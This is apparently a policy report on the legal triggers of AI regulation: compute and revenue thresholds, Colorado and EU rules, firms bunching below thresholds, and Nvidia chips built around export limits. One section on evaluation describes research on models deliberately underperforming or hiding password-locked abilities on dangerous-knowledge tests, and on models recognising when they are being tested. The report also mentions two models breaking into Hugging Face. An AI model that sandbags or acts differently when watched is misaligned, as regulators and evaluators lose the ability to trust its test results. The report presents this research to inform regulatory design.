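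In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank couldn't give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

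The ruling's test is what the bank does with the score, while New York's is mainly how much weight an employer assigns to it. The Court's test is better suited to cases where a human signs every refusal but never overrides the score. It is also harder to apply in advance. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores and another refuses 55%, SCHUFA may be making a decision when it sells a score to the first bank and only supplying information when it sells the same score to the second.

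A high refusal rate among applicants with poor scores doesn't prove that a bank relied on the score. These applicants often have low incomes or existing debts, and the bank might have refused most of them without seeing the score. To measure the score's influence, a regulator would need to compare similar applicants whose scores differed, or have loan officers decide some cases before they see the score.

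### Colorado's change of trigger

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before its duties were due to start. The 2024 act applied to AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in, decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and could alter the outcome. Companies would have had to run risk-management programs and assess each system's impact. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses criticized these duties as too broad.

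Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. Under the new law, the technology must "materially influence" a decision in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential government services. This means the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome. The older test required the output to be capable of affecting the outcome, but not to have actually affected it.

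The difference could be large. If a loan officer reads a computer's score in 1,000 cases and would have decided 50 of them differently without it, the score was capable of altering all 1,000 decisions but changed only 50. The new law, read strictly, covers those 50, and the lender cannot tell which they are. A court may well read it more broadly, because the act lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can affect an outcome. All 1,000 decisions count on that reading, and the new trigger is not much narrower than the old one.

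In another respect the new trigger is wider, because it covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used in judging a person, whether or not it is AI. The act excludes calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. A lender's handwritten points system could fall under the trigger once a program calculates the points, though the EU AI Act leaves such a system out.

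The duties, which start on January 1, 2027, are lighter than those of the 2024 act. A company must tell people that it uses the technology. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role, and the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. A false alarm therefore burdens a company less than under the 2024 act. But the new law drops the requirement to look for discrimination before the tool affects applicants, and a rejected applicant can't tell from the explanation of one decision whether the tool treats a whole group worse.

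The laws can treat the same tool differently. Suppose an employer's software predicts how well each applicant would perform, and a manager gives its score the same weight as an interview.

| Law | Influence required | Does it cover the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Only factor, heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | No |
| GDPR, after the SCHUFA ruling | Decision-maker draws strongly on the score | Probably not |
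| EU AI Act | None, if the system is for a listed use and profiles people | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Capable of altering the outcome | Yes, had it taken effect |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | More than trivial, and affects the outcome | Yes, from January 2027 |

### Models that belong to no sector

A general chatbot can write a birthday poem and rank job applicants. Only the second task belongs to a regulated sector, and the chatbot's maker may never learn that someone used it that way. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models make poor targets for regulation because their uses have no common purpose. A lawmaker who wants to regulate the model itself has to rely on technical features such as compute, which don't correspond to any particular harm.

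The EU's draft guidelines would apply the sector rules to general chatbots based on how they are marketed. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the whole system as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements suggested otherwise. The guidelines were still a draft in late July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

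This approach would miss fewer cases, but it could also subject a chatbot to the full high-risk duties when only a tiny share of its conversations concern jobs or loans. If the provider clearly excludes such uses, those duties can fall on the customer. A small firm that sets up a general chatbot to screen applicants changes the chatbot's purpose and may take on a provider's duties, including writing technical documentation for a model whose training it knows little about.

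Colorado divides the responsibility differently. It exempts a chatbot if its use policy prohibits using it for consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer that sets up a chatbot to rank applicants would lose the exemption, because the employer intends that use. The developer must provide documentation only if it offered the product for such decisions. This puts the main duty on the company that knows about the use, though an employer may not know that a recruiter has pasted applications into a personal account.

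Colorado also exempts tools that only summarize information for a person to review. A recruiter might choose whom to interview by reading a chatbot's three-line summaries of 300 applications. If the chatbot leaves out an applicant's most relevant job, that applicant may not get an interview, even though the software never scored or recommended anyone. The summary could affect the decision as much as a ranking would, but the company could argue that the law doesn't apply.

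### The context argument against compute

Supporters of sector rules reply that these difficulties are worth accepting because harm in hiring or lending depends on context. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a large pickup truck with a small Fiat. The truck is heavier and more powerful, but a careful driver taking it through a city at 10 miles per hour is less dangerous than an inexperienced teenager driving the Fiat at 90, and speed limits apply to both vehicles.

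Training compute can reveal little about the harm a model could do, as credit scoring shows. Suppose a bank fits a simple statistical model with 50 parameters to a million past loans, going through the data 100 times. By the usual formula, training takes 6 × 50 × 10^6 × 100 = 3 × 10^10 operations, which a phone could perform in seconds. California's threshold is about 3,000 trillion times higher. Yet if the model underrates people from certain neighborhoods, it could wrongly deny thousands of them a mortgage. If the bank instead used the same model to decide who receives a catalog, the harm would be trivial. The compute would be the same in both cases, so no compute threshold, however low, could separate the two uses.

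Climate modeling is a weaker example of a harmless activity that compute rules might catch or discourage, because SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models would leave out a model that only predicts the climate. Wang and colleagues mention this example, as do Frazier and Reddie. SB 53 likewise leaves out a model that can only do business analytics.

Frazier and Reddie want regulators to look at training data as well as use. A medical model trained on records from North American hospitals, for instance, may fail in a rural clinic in sub-Saharan Africa. Training data are informative when someone has chosen a use to compare them with. They are less informative for a general model, whose data come from much of the internet and fit no single use especially well or badly. Frazier and Reddie accept that compute could still trigger closer scrutiny of data and intended uses.

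Wang and colleagues would also allow a technical proxy, but only if rules about uses are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the proxy's benefits outweigh its harms. Bias in hiring fails the first condition because a city can regulate what employers do, even if New York has done it badly. Help with building a biological weapon more plausibly meets all three. Someone seeking that help will not declare a sector, and punishing them afterward would be too late.

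A sector rule also can't cover a model before someone uses it for a regulated purpose. Nobody was using the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to decide who got a job, a loan or a school place, so neither Colorado's law nor New York City's would have applied to them.

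## How companies change their products and structure to avoid a trigger

When a law imposes a burden based on a measurable property, companies have a reason to change that property, which also changes what the trigger misses and what it catches by mistake. Economists have studied these reactions mainly in taxation, labor law and fuel standards, where they can compare thousands of firms or products. The clearest example in AI is how companies responded to US limits on chip exports.

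### When it pays to move below a line

A notch is a point at which a small change in a measured property brings a large jump in legal burden. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, distinguishes notches from kinks, where the burden starts to rise faster but doesn't jump. A company just above a notch has a reason to move below it if

*C* > *K*,

where *C* is the cost of the duty and *K* is what the company loses by making the change.

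SB 53 places heavier duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose those duties cost a developer $2 million a year, and half of each extra dollar of its sales is profit. If it expects revenue of $503 million, it could avoid the duties by giving up $3 million of sales, which would cost it $1.5 million in profit. If it expects $510 million, it would have to give up $5 million in profit to save $2 million. On these assumptions, only developers expecting between $500 million and $504 million would gain by limiting their sales to avoid the duties.

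A small cut in training compute has little effect on a model's performance. Under DeepMind's scaling formula, cutting a planned run from 1.1 × 10^26 operations to 10^26 adds about 1.5% to the part of the loss that training can reduce, and it saves about $17 million in chip time. Cutting a run of 3 × 10^26 to the same level would add about 19%, which could leave the model well behind its competitors. Companies are therefore most likely to avoid a compute threshold when their planned runs are only slightly above it.

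A company can avoid a trigger by reducing the measured property, changing a label or its legal form, or withdrawing from the market. Reducing the property makes people safer only if the property contributes to the danger. Training a smaller model usually produces a less capable one, but a factory that stops hiring at 49 workers is no safer to work in. A new label, such as Tesla's classification of its driving software as Level 2, doesn't change the product itself, though it can change how people use it. Withdrawal protects people from harm caused by using the product in that market, but it also deprives them of the benefits and doesn't protect them from someone who uses the product abroad to attack them.

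### Japanese cars that gained weight

Japan sets fuel-economy targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standards that applied until 2010, the target dropped from 13 km per liter to 10.5 once a car's weight reached 1,520 kg. Each carmaker had to meet its targets on average across its sales, so adding a few kilograms to one model could make the whole standard easier to meet.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, whose final version appeared in 2018, looked for cars that had gained weight for this reason. They had data on every new car sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, with between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They estimated bunching, an excess of products just on the cheaper side of a notch, in four steps:

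1. They sorted the cars into groups 10 kg wide and counted the versions in each group.
2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, ignoring the groups at the steps in the standard.
3. They subtracted the curve's prediction from the actual count at each step.
4. They raised the curve at the weights below each step, because the extra cars must have come from there, and recalculated until the totals matched.

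From 2001 to 2008, there were 285 more versions at 1,520 kg than the curve predicted, counting each year's versions separately. The actual count was about 389, or 3.75 times the predicted 104. Carmakers are estimated to have made about 10% of all versions heavier because of the rule, by an average of 110 kg.

When the government introduced a new standard in 2009 with steps at different weights, the clusters moved to those weights. This suggests that the standard caused the clusters, rather than something like a common engine or frame that happened to put cars at a round number. Very small cars, known as kei-cars, provide another check, because most of them are in a weight range where the new target hardly changes with weight. When the government offered a subsidy for beating the target, most ordinary cars that newly qualified had gained both fuel economy and weight, while the kei-cars that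 qualified had gained fuel economy and lost a little weight.

The extra weight made the cars burn more fuel, although the standard was meant to reduce fuel use. It also made them more dangerous to pedestrians and people in other cars. Ito and Sallee estimate that each year's sales of 5 million cars would lead to about 100 additional deaths over the cars' lifetimes. The estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that the heavier versions sold as well as the others.

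The basic method can also overestimate bunching. Marx (2018), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, shows that it did so for charities, and that its estimates can be wrong when a unit's size this year depends on its size last year. He recommends following the same units over time.

### French firms with 49 employees

A French firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll. It also pays more to lay off ten or more people at once. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) measured how firms responded to these rules, using tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Their main estimates cover manufacturers in 2000.

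The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France has more firms with 46 to 49 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer with 50 to about 58. Above that range the number falls smoothly again, but from a lower level. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2012) also reports a cluster at 49.

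Garicano and colleagues estimate from the shape of this break that the rules are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor for firms above the threshold. For a firm hiring its fiftieth worker, the cost is about a fifth of an average worker's yearly wage, or roughly €6,700. The estimated tax depends on how quickly firms are assumed to become harder to manage as they grow, and it ranges from 0.7% to 5.9% under other plausible assumptions.

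Most of the response seems to come from firms actually limiting their hiring. Firms just below the 50-employee threshold invest more per worker, and their employees work about 1,710 hours a year instead of the expected 1,650. A firm that was only lying about its headcount would have no reason to misstate those figures too. Splitting into subsidiaries can't explain the whole pattern either, because the break also appears among independent firms. The break is weaker when subsidiaries are added up by business group, so some groups may have split to stay below the threshold.

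The rules' effect on safety is harder to judge. Workers in a firm that stays at 49 employees don't get the health and safety committee, and the firms that limit their size this way are unusually productive. Garicano and colleagues estimate the total cost at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. They acknowledge that this leaves out possible wider benefits, such as lower public health costs if the committees prevent accidents.

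The two French studies disagree about whether part of the burden is a one-time cost. Gourio and Roys model the burden as a cost that a firm pays when it first reaches 50 employees, plus a continuing tax. Garicano and colleagues object that firms that once had 50 or more employees still cluster at 49, although they should already have paid any one-time cost. This matters for AI laws because a developer that has already built a compliance system has less reason to avoid later duties than one that faces a new audit every year.

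### Chips designed to meet export limits

Under the US export rule of October 2022, an AI chip needed a license for export to China if it met two thresholds. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. The second was an interconnect rate, the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect rate of 600 gigabytes per second.

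The rule covered only chips that met all its conditions, so Nvidia had to change only one of them. For the A800, it reduced the interconnect speed to 400 GB/s and left the processing speed alone. It did the same with the more powerful H100, and the resulting H800 had a processing score more than three times the limit.

A slower interconnect makes training harder, because a large run spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can partly compensate with better software. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips and arranged the work so that the chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Even after the redesign, then, Chinese developers had hardware good enough to train a leading model.

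In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the interconnect test and added a test for performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. The strictest controls now covered any chip with a score of at least 4,800, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Lighter controls, which could require notifying the government before a sale, covered chips with scores from 2,400 to 4,800 and densities from 1.6 to 5.92, as well as chips with scores of at least 1,600 and densities from 3.2 to 5.92.

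Nvidia responded with three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2.

| Chip | Processing score | Interconnect or density | How it stayed outside the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | Interconnect 400 | Interconnect below 600 |
| H800 | About 15,800 | Interconnect 400 | Interconnect below 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Density 2.9 | Score below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
| L20 | 1,912 | Density 3.1 | Score below 2,400 and density below 3.2 |
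| L2 | 1,544 | Density 5.2 | Score below 1,600 |

The H20's score was only 1.3% below a limit, but this time the change to the chip was large. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's processing speed, which makes it much worse for training. It is better suited to running finished models. To produce each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more than processing speed. The H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the original H100's, and the 2023 rule didn't measure memory speed.

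In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a license, as did any chip that matched its memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed this decision that summer, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the far more powerful H200.

### The current export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, put the December decision into law. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, now considers applications to sell a chip to China case by case if the chip's score is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Previously, it refused them by default. The H200 scores about 15,800, almost seven times the H20's score.

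The rule sets looser performance limits but gives companies less reason to design a chip around them. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a new chip designed only for China doesn't qualify. Exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before shipment. Shipments of a product to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States.

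AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, just below the new limit of 21,000. The government appears to have set the limit to fit the chip, and the small gap is not a sign of avoidance. AMD launched the chip in 2024, more than a year before the rule, and the bureau names it as an example of a chip that the policy covers.

Companies can also respond to export limits by changing where they hold the chips and for whom. Since November 2023, a company with its headquarters or parent in China has needed a license for its foreign offices too. The bureau repeated this in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But such a company could still rent computing power from someone else's data center in another country.

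The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the controls to this arrangement on November 19. The rule requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Operators that already do so have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Shipments to American-owned companies in those countries can be exempt.

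"Significant" means a combined processing score above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 758 H200 chips would reach that total. A company could stay below the threshold with slightly fewer chips and, running them at half their peak speed, still match the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 in about 100 days.

The rule adds together data centers that are linked to share their workload, so an operator can't avoid it just by splitting one system across several buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This might keep an operator's other business outside the rule, but it would not by itself reduce the computing power that Chinese customers receive.

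The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. The exemption depends on how a customer uses the chips, and the same chips can train a language model. The bureau will therefore need to check what customers do with them, or a customer could get the exemption just by calling its system a recommender.

### Leaving a market

A company that can't cheaply redesign a product may keep it out of places where the duty applies. Ito and Sallee cite a study of the US Clean Air Act, which imposes stricter limits in counties with dirty air and exempts small plants. The study found that firms located in counties with looser rules, but found no evidence that they kept their plants small to qualify for the exemption.

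Meta said in July 2024 that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which work with images as well as text, in the European Union. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The license for Llama 3.2, released that September, does not grant people living in the EU or companies based there the right to use its multimodal models. The 2025 terms for Llama 4 contained a similar exclusion.

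The EU's compute threshold doesn't explain why Meta held back some Llama 3.2 models there. Two months earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B in the EU, even though that model was over the threshold. The largest model it held back had only 90 billion parameters. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet started, and Meta's dispute with European regulators was mainly about using people's posts as training data.

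The exclusion also did little to keep the models away from Europeans. It does not apply to people who use products built on the models, so a company outside the EU could offer such products to European customers. But European researchers and businesses lost the right to study or adapt the models.

Tencent's license for Hunyuan-Large, an open-weight model from November 2024, excludes the EU. By the usual formula, training the model took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The license doesn't give a reason for the exclusion, but Tencent may have wanted to avoid the lighter duties for ordinary general-purpose models, data-protection law, or legal risk in general.

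Some withdrawals are temporary. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay Apple Intelligence in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on very large platforms. It brought the features to European iPhones the next spring. A company may announce a delay partly to put pressure on regulators, so an announcement alone is weak evidence that a rule has made a product impossible to sell.

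### Whether AI developers avoid compute and revenue thresholds

There is no documented case of an AI developer shrinking a training run to stay below 10^25 or 10^26 operations, or limiting its revenue or restructuring its business to stay below California's $500 million threshold. A developer could hide or split a training run, and counts based on published figures would not reveal either. The documented cases in AI involve chips, product labels, market withdrawal, and disputes over whether a law applies at all, as with New York City's law on hiring tools.

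McCandlish's disclosure that most of the 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't show avoidance, because a developer that gets the same ability from less compute saves money whether or not a law exists. At $3 per chip-hour, halving a run of 10^26 operations saves more than $80 million. To separate avoidance from ordinary efficiency, an investigator would have to look for differences such as these:

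| Evidence | Ordinary efficiency | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute near the line | Models are spread smoothly across it | Many models are just below it and few just above |
| Where the developer stops cutting | Where further cuts would cost too much ability | Just below the line |
| Timing | Savings begin before the law and continue after it | Plans change once the law is likely to pass |
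| Lawmakers move the line | Models stay on the same trend | The cluster moves to the new line |
| Internal records | Staff discuss cost and performance | Staff discuss whether the law will apply |

Nvidia's chips for China meet most of these tests. They appeared soon after each rule, their scores were close to the limits, and Nvidia changed the designs when the measures changed. There is much less evidence for AI models. GPT-5 had a smaller training run, but Epoch AI attributed this to efficiency, and OpenAI released the model before Governor Newsom signed SB 53.

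Without training compute figures for each Claude model, nobody can check whether the models cluster below 10^26 operations. But Anthropic's proposal for a lower federal threshold suggests it wasn't trying to stay below 10^26. Anthropic would also gain little by avoiding SB 53's reporting duties, since it already publishes safety reports.

Even with good figures, bunching would be hard to detect among so few models. Kumar and Manning expect roughly 15 models a year near the frontier. If these were spread evenly over a tenfold range of compute on a logarithmic scale, and a threshold lay inside that range, about 1.5 of them would fall between 80% and 100% of the threshold. Three or more would fall there about one year in five, even if no company was avoiding the threshold. The Japanese study, by contrast, found 285 extra versions at a single step.

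Inaccurate estimates would make the pattern even harder to see. Garicano and colleagues show that if their employment figures had typically been wrong by a factor of about 1.6, the break at 50 employees would have been almost invisible on a chart. Outside estimates of a model's training compute are often less accurate than that.

Avoiding SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would be harder to hide, since companies keep audited accounts, but it may also be rare. The law counts affiliates' revenue together, so a company can't get under the threshold simply by splitting itself up. A successful AI company can also grow from well below $500 million to well above it within a year, and turning away customers to save the cost of a few reports would rarely make sense. A company that was growing slowly, or that faced a much more expensive duty, would have a stronger motive.

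If Congress lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, researchers could look for the kind of shift that Ito and Sallee found when Japan changed its weight limits. They would need compute figures for models above and below the old and new thresholds, including models whose developers don't have to file reports.

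## Designs that reduce the errors

A developer that shrinks a training run to just under 10^25 operations may still face the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, because the European Commission can impose them on individual models below that threshold. It can also exempt individual models above it.

### Rebuttal and designation in the EU

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 operations only creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities, and the burden of disproving it falls on the developer.

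Under Article 52, a developer notifying the Commission that a model meets the threshold may also argue that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk label. Nothing in the article suspends the developer's duties in the meantime, so making a weak argument does not delay them.

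Designation works in the opposite direction. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts, applying the seven criteria in Annex XIII.

| Criterion | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Training input |
| Quality or size of the training data | Training input |
| Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy | Training input |
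| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Design |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Capability |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | Reach |
| Number of registered end users | Reach |

Only the fifth criterion concerns what a model can do when tested. The European Commission's preliminary view is that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Designation covers only general-purpose models, so a tool that only designs proteins is excluded, even though the criteria mention biological sequences.

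The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months if the provider has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current.

Rebuttal reduces false alarms and designation reduces misses, but both take expert time. When the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Under Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, if all the models above the threshold were on sale in the EU, each of those 36 people would have to follow between three and nine of them.

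Designation can fail because nobody has to tell the Commission about a model expected to stay below the threshold. Outsiders can download and test an open-weight model, but they may never hear about a closed one. Rebuttal is vulnerable because the developer holds most of the evidence, and its case is helped when its model performs poorly on tests.

There is little practice to judge by so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The first test of enforcement, over incidents at AI laboratories, came in October, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have published any designation of a model below the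 threshold or any accepted rebuttal, so its error rate on such decisions is unknown.

### Changing the number

A legislature can also delegate the power to change the threshold. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10^25 threshold by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. As the Center for Data Innovation points out, the Act names better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change.

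In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new definition, and the legislature has to pass a bill to adopt it. Bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and taking effect sooner requires a two-thirds vote or some other special route, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The department's first recommendation, due on January 1, 2027, would therefore ordinarily change the law in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a compute threshold that was right when recommended would be three times too high when it took effect. The department could recommend a lower threshold to allow for this, but it would be guessing how much lower, because estimates of the yearly fall vary widely.

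The slower procedure has advantages. Elected legislators decide whom the state regulates, and companies have months of warning. Under a fast procedure, a developer might start a run of 8 × 10^24 operations and learn halfway through that the threshold had dropped to 5 × 10^24. The Commission could avoid this by applying a new figure only to runs that start after the change, though this would leave some capable models out for a while.

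Regulators may also not use their power to update a threshold. The Commission has been able to amend its threshold since August 2024 and has left it at 10^25. The US government did use such a power for its supercomputer export controls, but the controls failed anyway. Updating can correct an outdated number, but it doesn't help if the property being measured no longer indicates the danger.

### Definitions based on what models can do

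The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to replace the numerical threshold with a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, would consult companies and write the definition, with a process for updating it. This could reduce both kinds of error by covering small models with dangerous abilities and excluding large models without them.

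The companies that build these models favor a similar approach for their own safety policies. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares several kinds of threshold and describes capability as a workable compromise. A threshold set directly in terms of risk, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be closest to what matters. Aviation regulators can set one because they have long records of crashes and understand how aircraft fail, but nobody has comparable data for AI. Testers can still check for a specific capability, such as whether a model gives clear instructions for making a lethal pathogen. The forum concedes that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people use a system after its release.

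A capability-based definition can be absolute, covering every model that has a given ability, or relative, comparing each model with the best models of its time. The AI Act uses a relative definition, under which high-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Center for Data Innovation praises this approach and wants the category to stay small, but it also wants the definition to be based on the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. These aims conflict once such a capability spreads, because a definition based on it would then cover many models.

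Suppose three models in 2027 can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and sixty can in 2030. An absolute definition would cover all sixty. A relative one might cover only the dozen best models of 2030 and would drop the original three, although they could still give the same help. As with outdated models above a compute threshold, which models the law should cover depends on its purpose, and Congress would have to settle that before technical staff could write the definition.

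A relative definition also needs a reference point. If the strongest models haven't been released, the government would have to compare other models against secret results, and a small developer couldn't determine on its own whether the law applied. Using only public models as the reference would lower the bar, so the law would cover more developers.

Companies already use capability thresholds voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found them in every policy it studied in 2024, and twelve companies had published policies by the time of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A company typically names a dangerous ability, tests for it and promises stronger protections if a model has it. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave low scores to the policies of twelve developers. The median was about 18%, and a company that adopted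 every leading practice among its peers would have scored only 54%. The commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. These scores cover risk management as a whole, and they are stronger evidence against letting developers write their own thresholds than against capability thresholds themselves.

### What tests can miss

The main objection to a capability-based trigger is that test results arrive late. A developer can test a model partway through training, but someone may steal the model before the developer has the full results. The model's abilities can also grow after the test, when users connect it to new tools or let it reason for longer.

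Tests also depend on the developer's cooperation, because outside testers need access, time and often a version of the model without its usual safeguards. A dishonest developer could give them a weakened model. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple instructions could make leading models do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge while still doing well on general ones. They also trained models to hide this knowledge unless the user supplied a password.

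A model may do this without its developer's help if it recognizes a test. Joe Needham and colleagues measured this ability in 2025 with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for their human baseline and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, warns that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Recognizing a test removes one reason to trust a good result, though it doesn't prove that the model will underperform.

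Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute should only determine which models must be tested for danger. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, treats compute as a first filter, as do the Frontier Model Forum and Heim and Koessler. Under such a filter, the duty to cooperate with testers can begin before training, when there is nothing to hide yet. A model also can't lower its training compute by behaving differently when observed.

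This answers the objection about lateness and part of the one about cooperation. It doesn't solve the problem of hidden abilities, because a model that underperforms will pass the second stage. Testers can make hiding harder by briefly training the model on the dangerous task. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a few good demonstrations were often enough to recover abilities they had locked behind a password. A regulator could also compare a model's results with those of other models trained on similar compute, and test it again if its score is surprisingly poor.

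### How a two-stage trigger would work

In a two-stage law, crossing a low compute threshold would trigger only a notification and a standard set of tests. Expensive duties, such as outside audits and strong protection against theft, would apply only if the test results crossed a capability limit. The developer would repeat the tests after major updates. The lower threshold reduces misses, and the tests reduce the false alarms it would otherwise cause.

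The drawback is that many more developers have to submit to testing. In the dispute between Anthropic and David Sacks over a threshold of 10^25 operations, Sacks's worry about small companies is much weaker if crossing the threshold leads to a test instead of a full compliance program.

Under a two-stage law, few companies would shrink a training run to avoid a cheap test. The large increase in burden would come at the capability limit instead, so a developer with a borderline model would have a reason to score slightly lower. Test scores may be easier to manipulate than compute, which is a reason to have someone other than the developer run the tests.

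### Two designs in the 1,000-model example

In the earlier example, a compute threshold covered 12 of 20 dangerous models and 30 of 980 harmless ones. Suppose again that the duty costs $20 million per model and prevents $100 million of harm for each dangerous model it covers.

The first design keeps the threshold but lets developers rebut it and lets the regulator designate models below it. Developers of 20 harmless models persuade the regulator to release them from the obligations. The regulator also designates four models below the threshold, three of which are dangerous. The regulator's reviews cost $40 million in total.

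The second design lowers the threshold until it covers 200 models, 18 of them dangerous. All 200 take a test that costs $200,000 per model, or $40 million in total. The test flags 15 of the 18 dangerous models and 18 of the 182 harmless ones. Only the 33 flagged models owe the $20 million duty. The last row of the table shows the case where some models hide their abilities and the test flags only 9 of the 18 dangerous ones.

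| Design | Dangerous models under the full duty | Harmless models under it | Miss rate | Precision | Harm prevented minus costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | 12 | 30 | 40% | 29% | $360 million |
| Rebuttal and designation | 15 | 11 | 25% | 58% | $940 million |
| Two stages | 15 | 18 | 25% | 45% | $800 million |
| Two stages, some abilities hidden | 9 | 18 | 55% | 33% | $320 million |

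The ranking depends on invented inputs, so the points at which it changes are more useful than the totals. If the regulator designates no models below the threshold, the first design is worth $720 million and the two-stage law does better. The two-stage law beats the plain compute threshold only if its test catches at least 10 of the 18 dangerous models. A legislature choosing between these designs is therefore relying either on its regulator to notice models that nobody has to report or on the quality of its tests.

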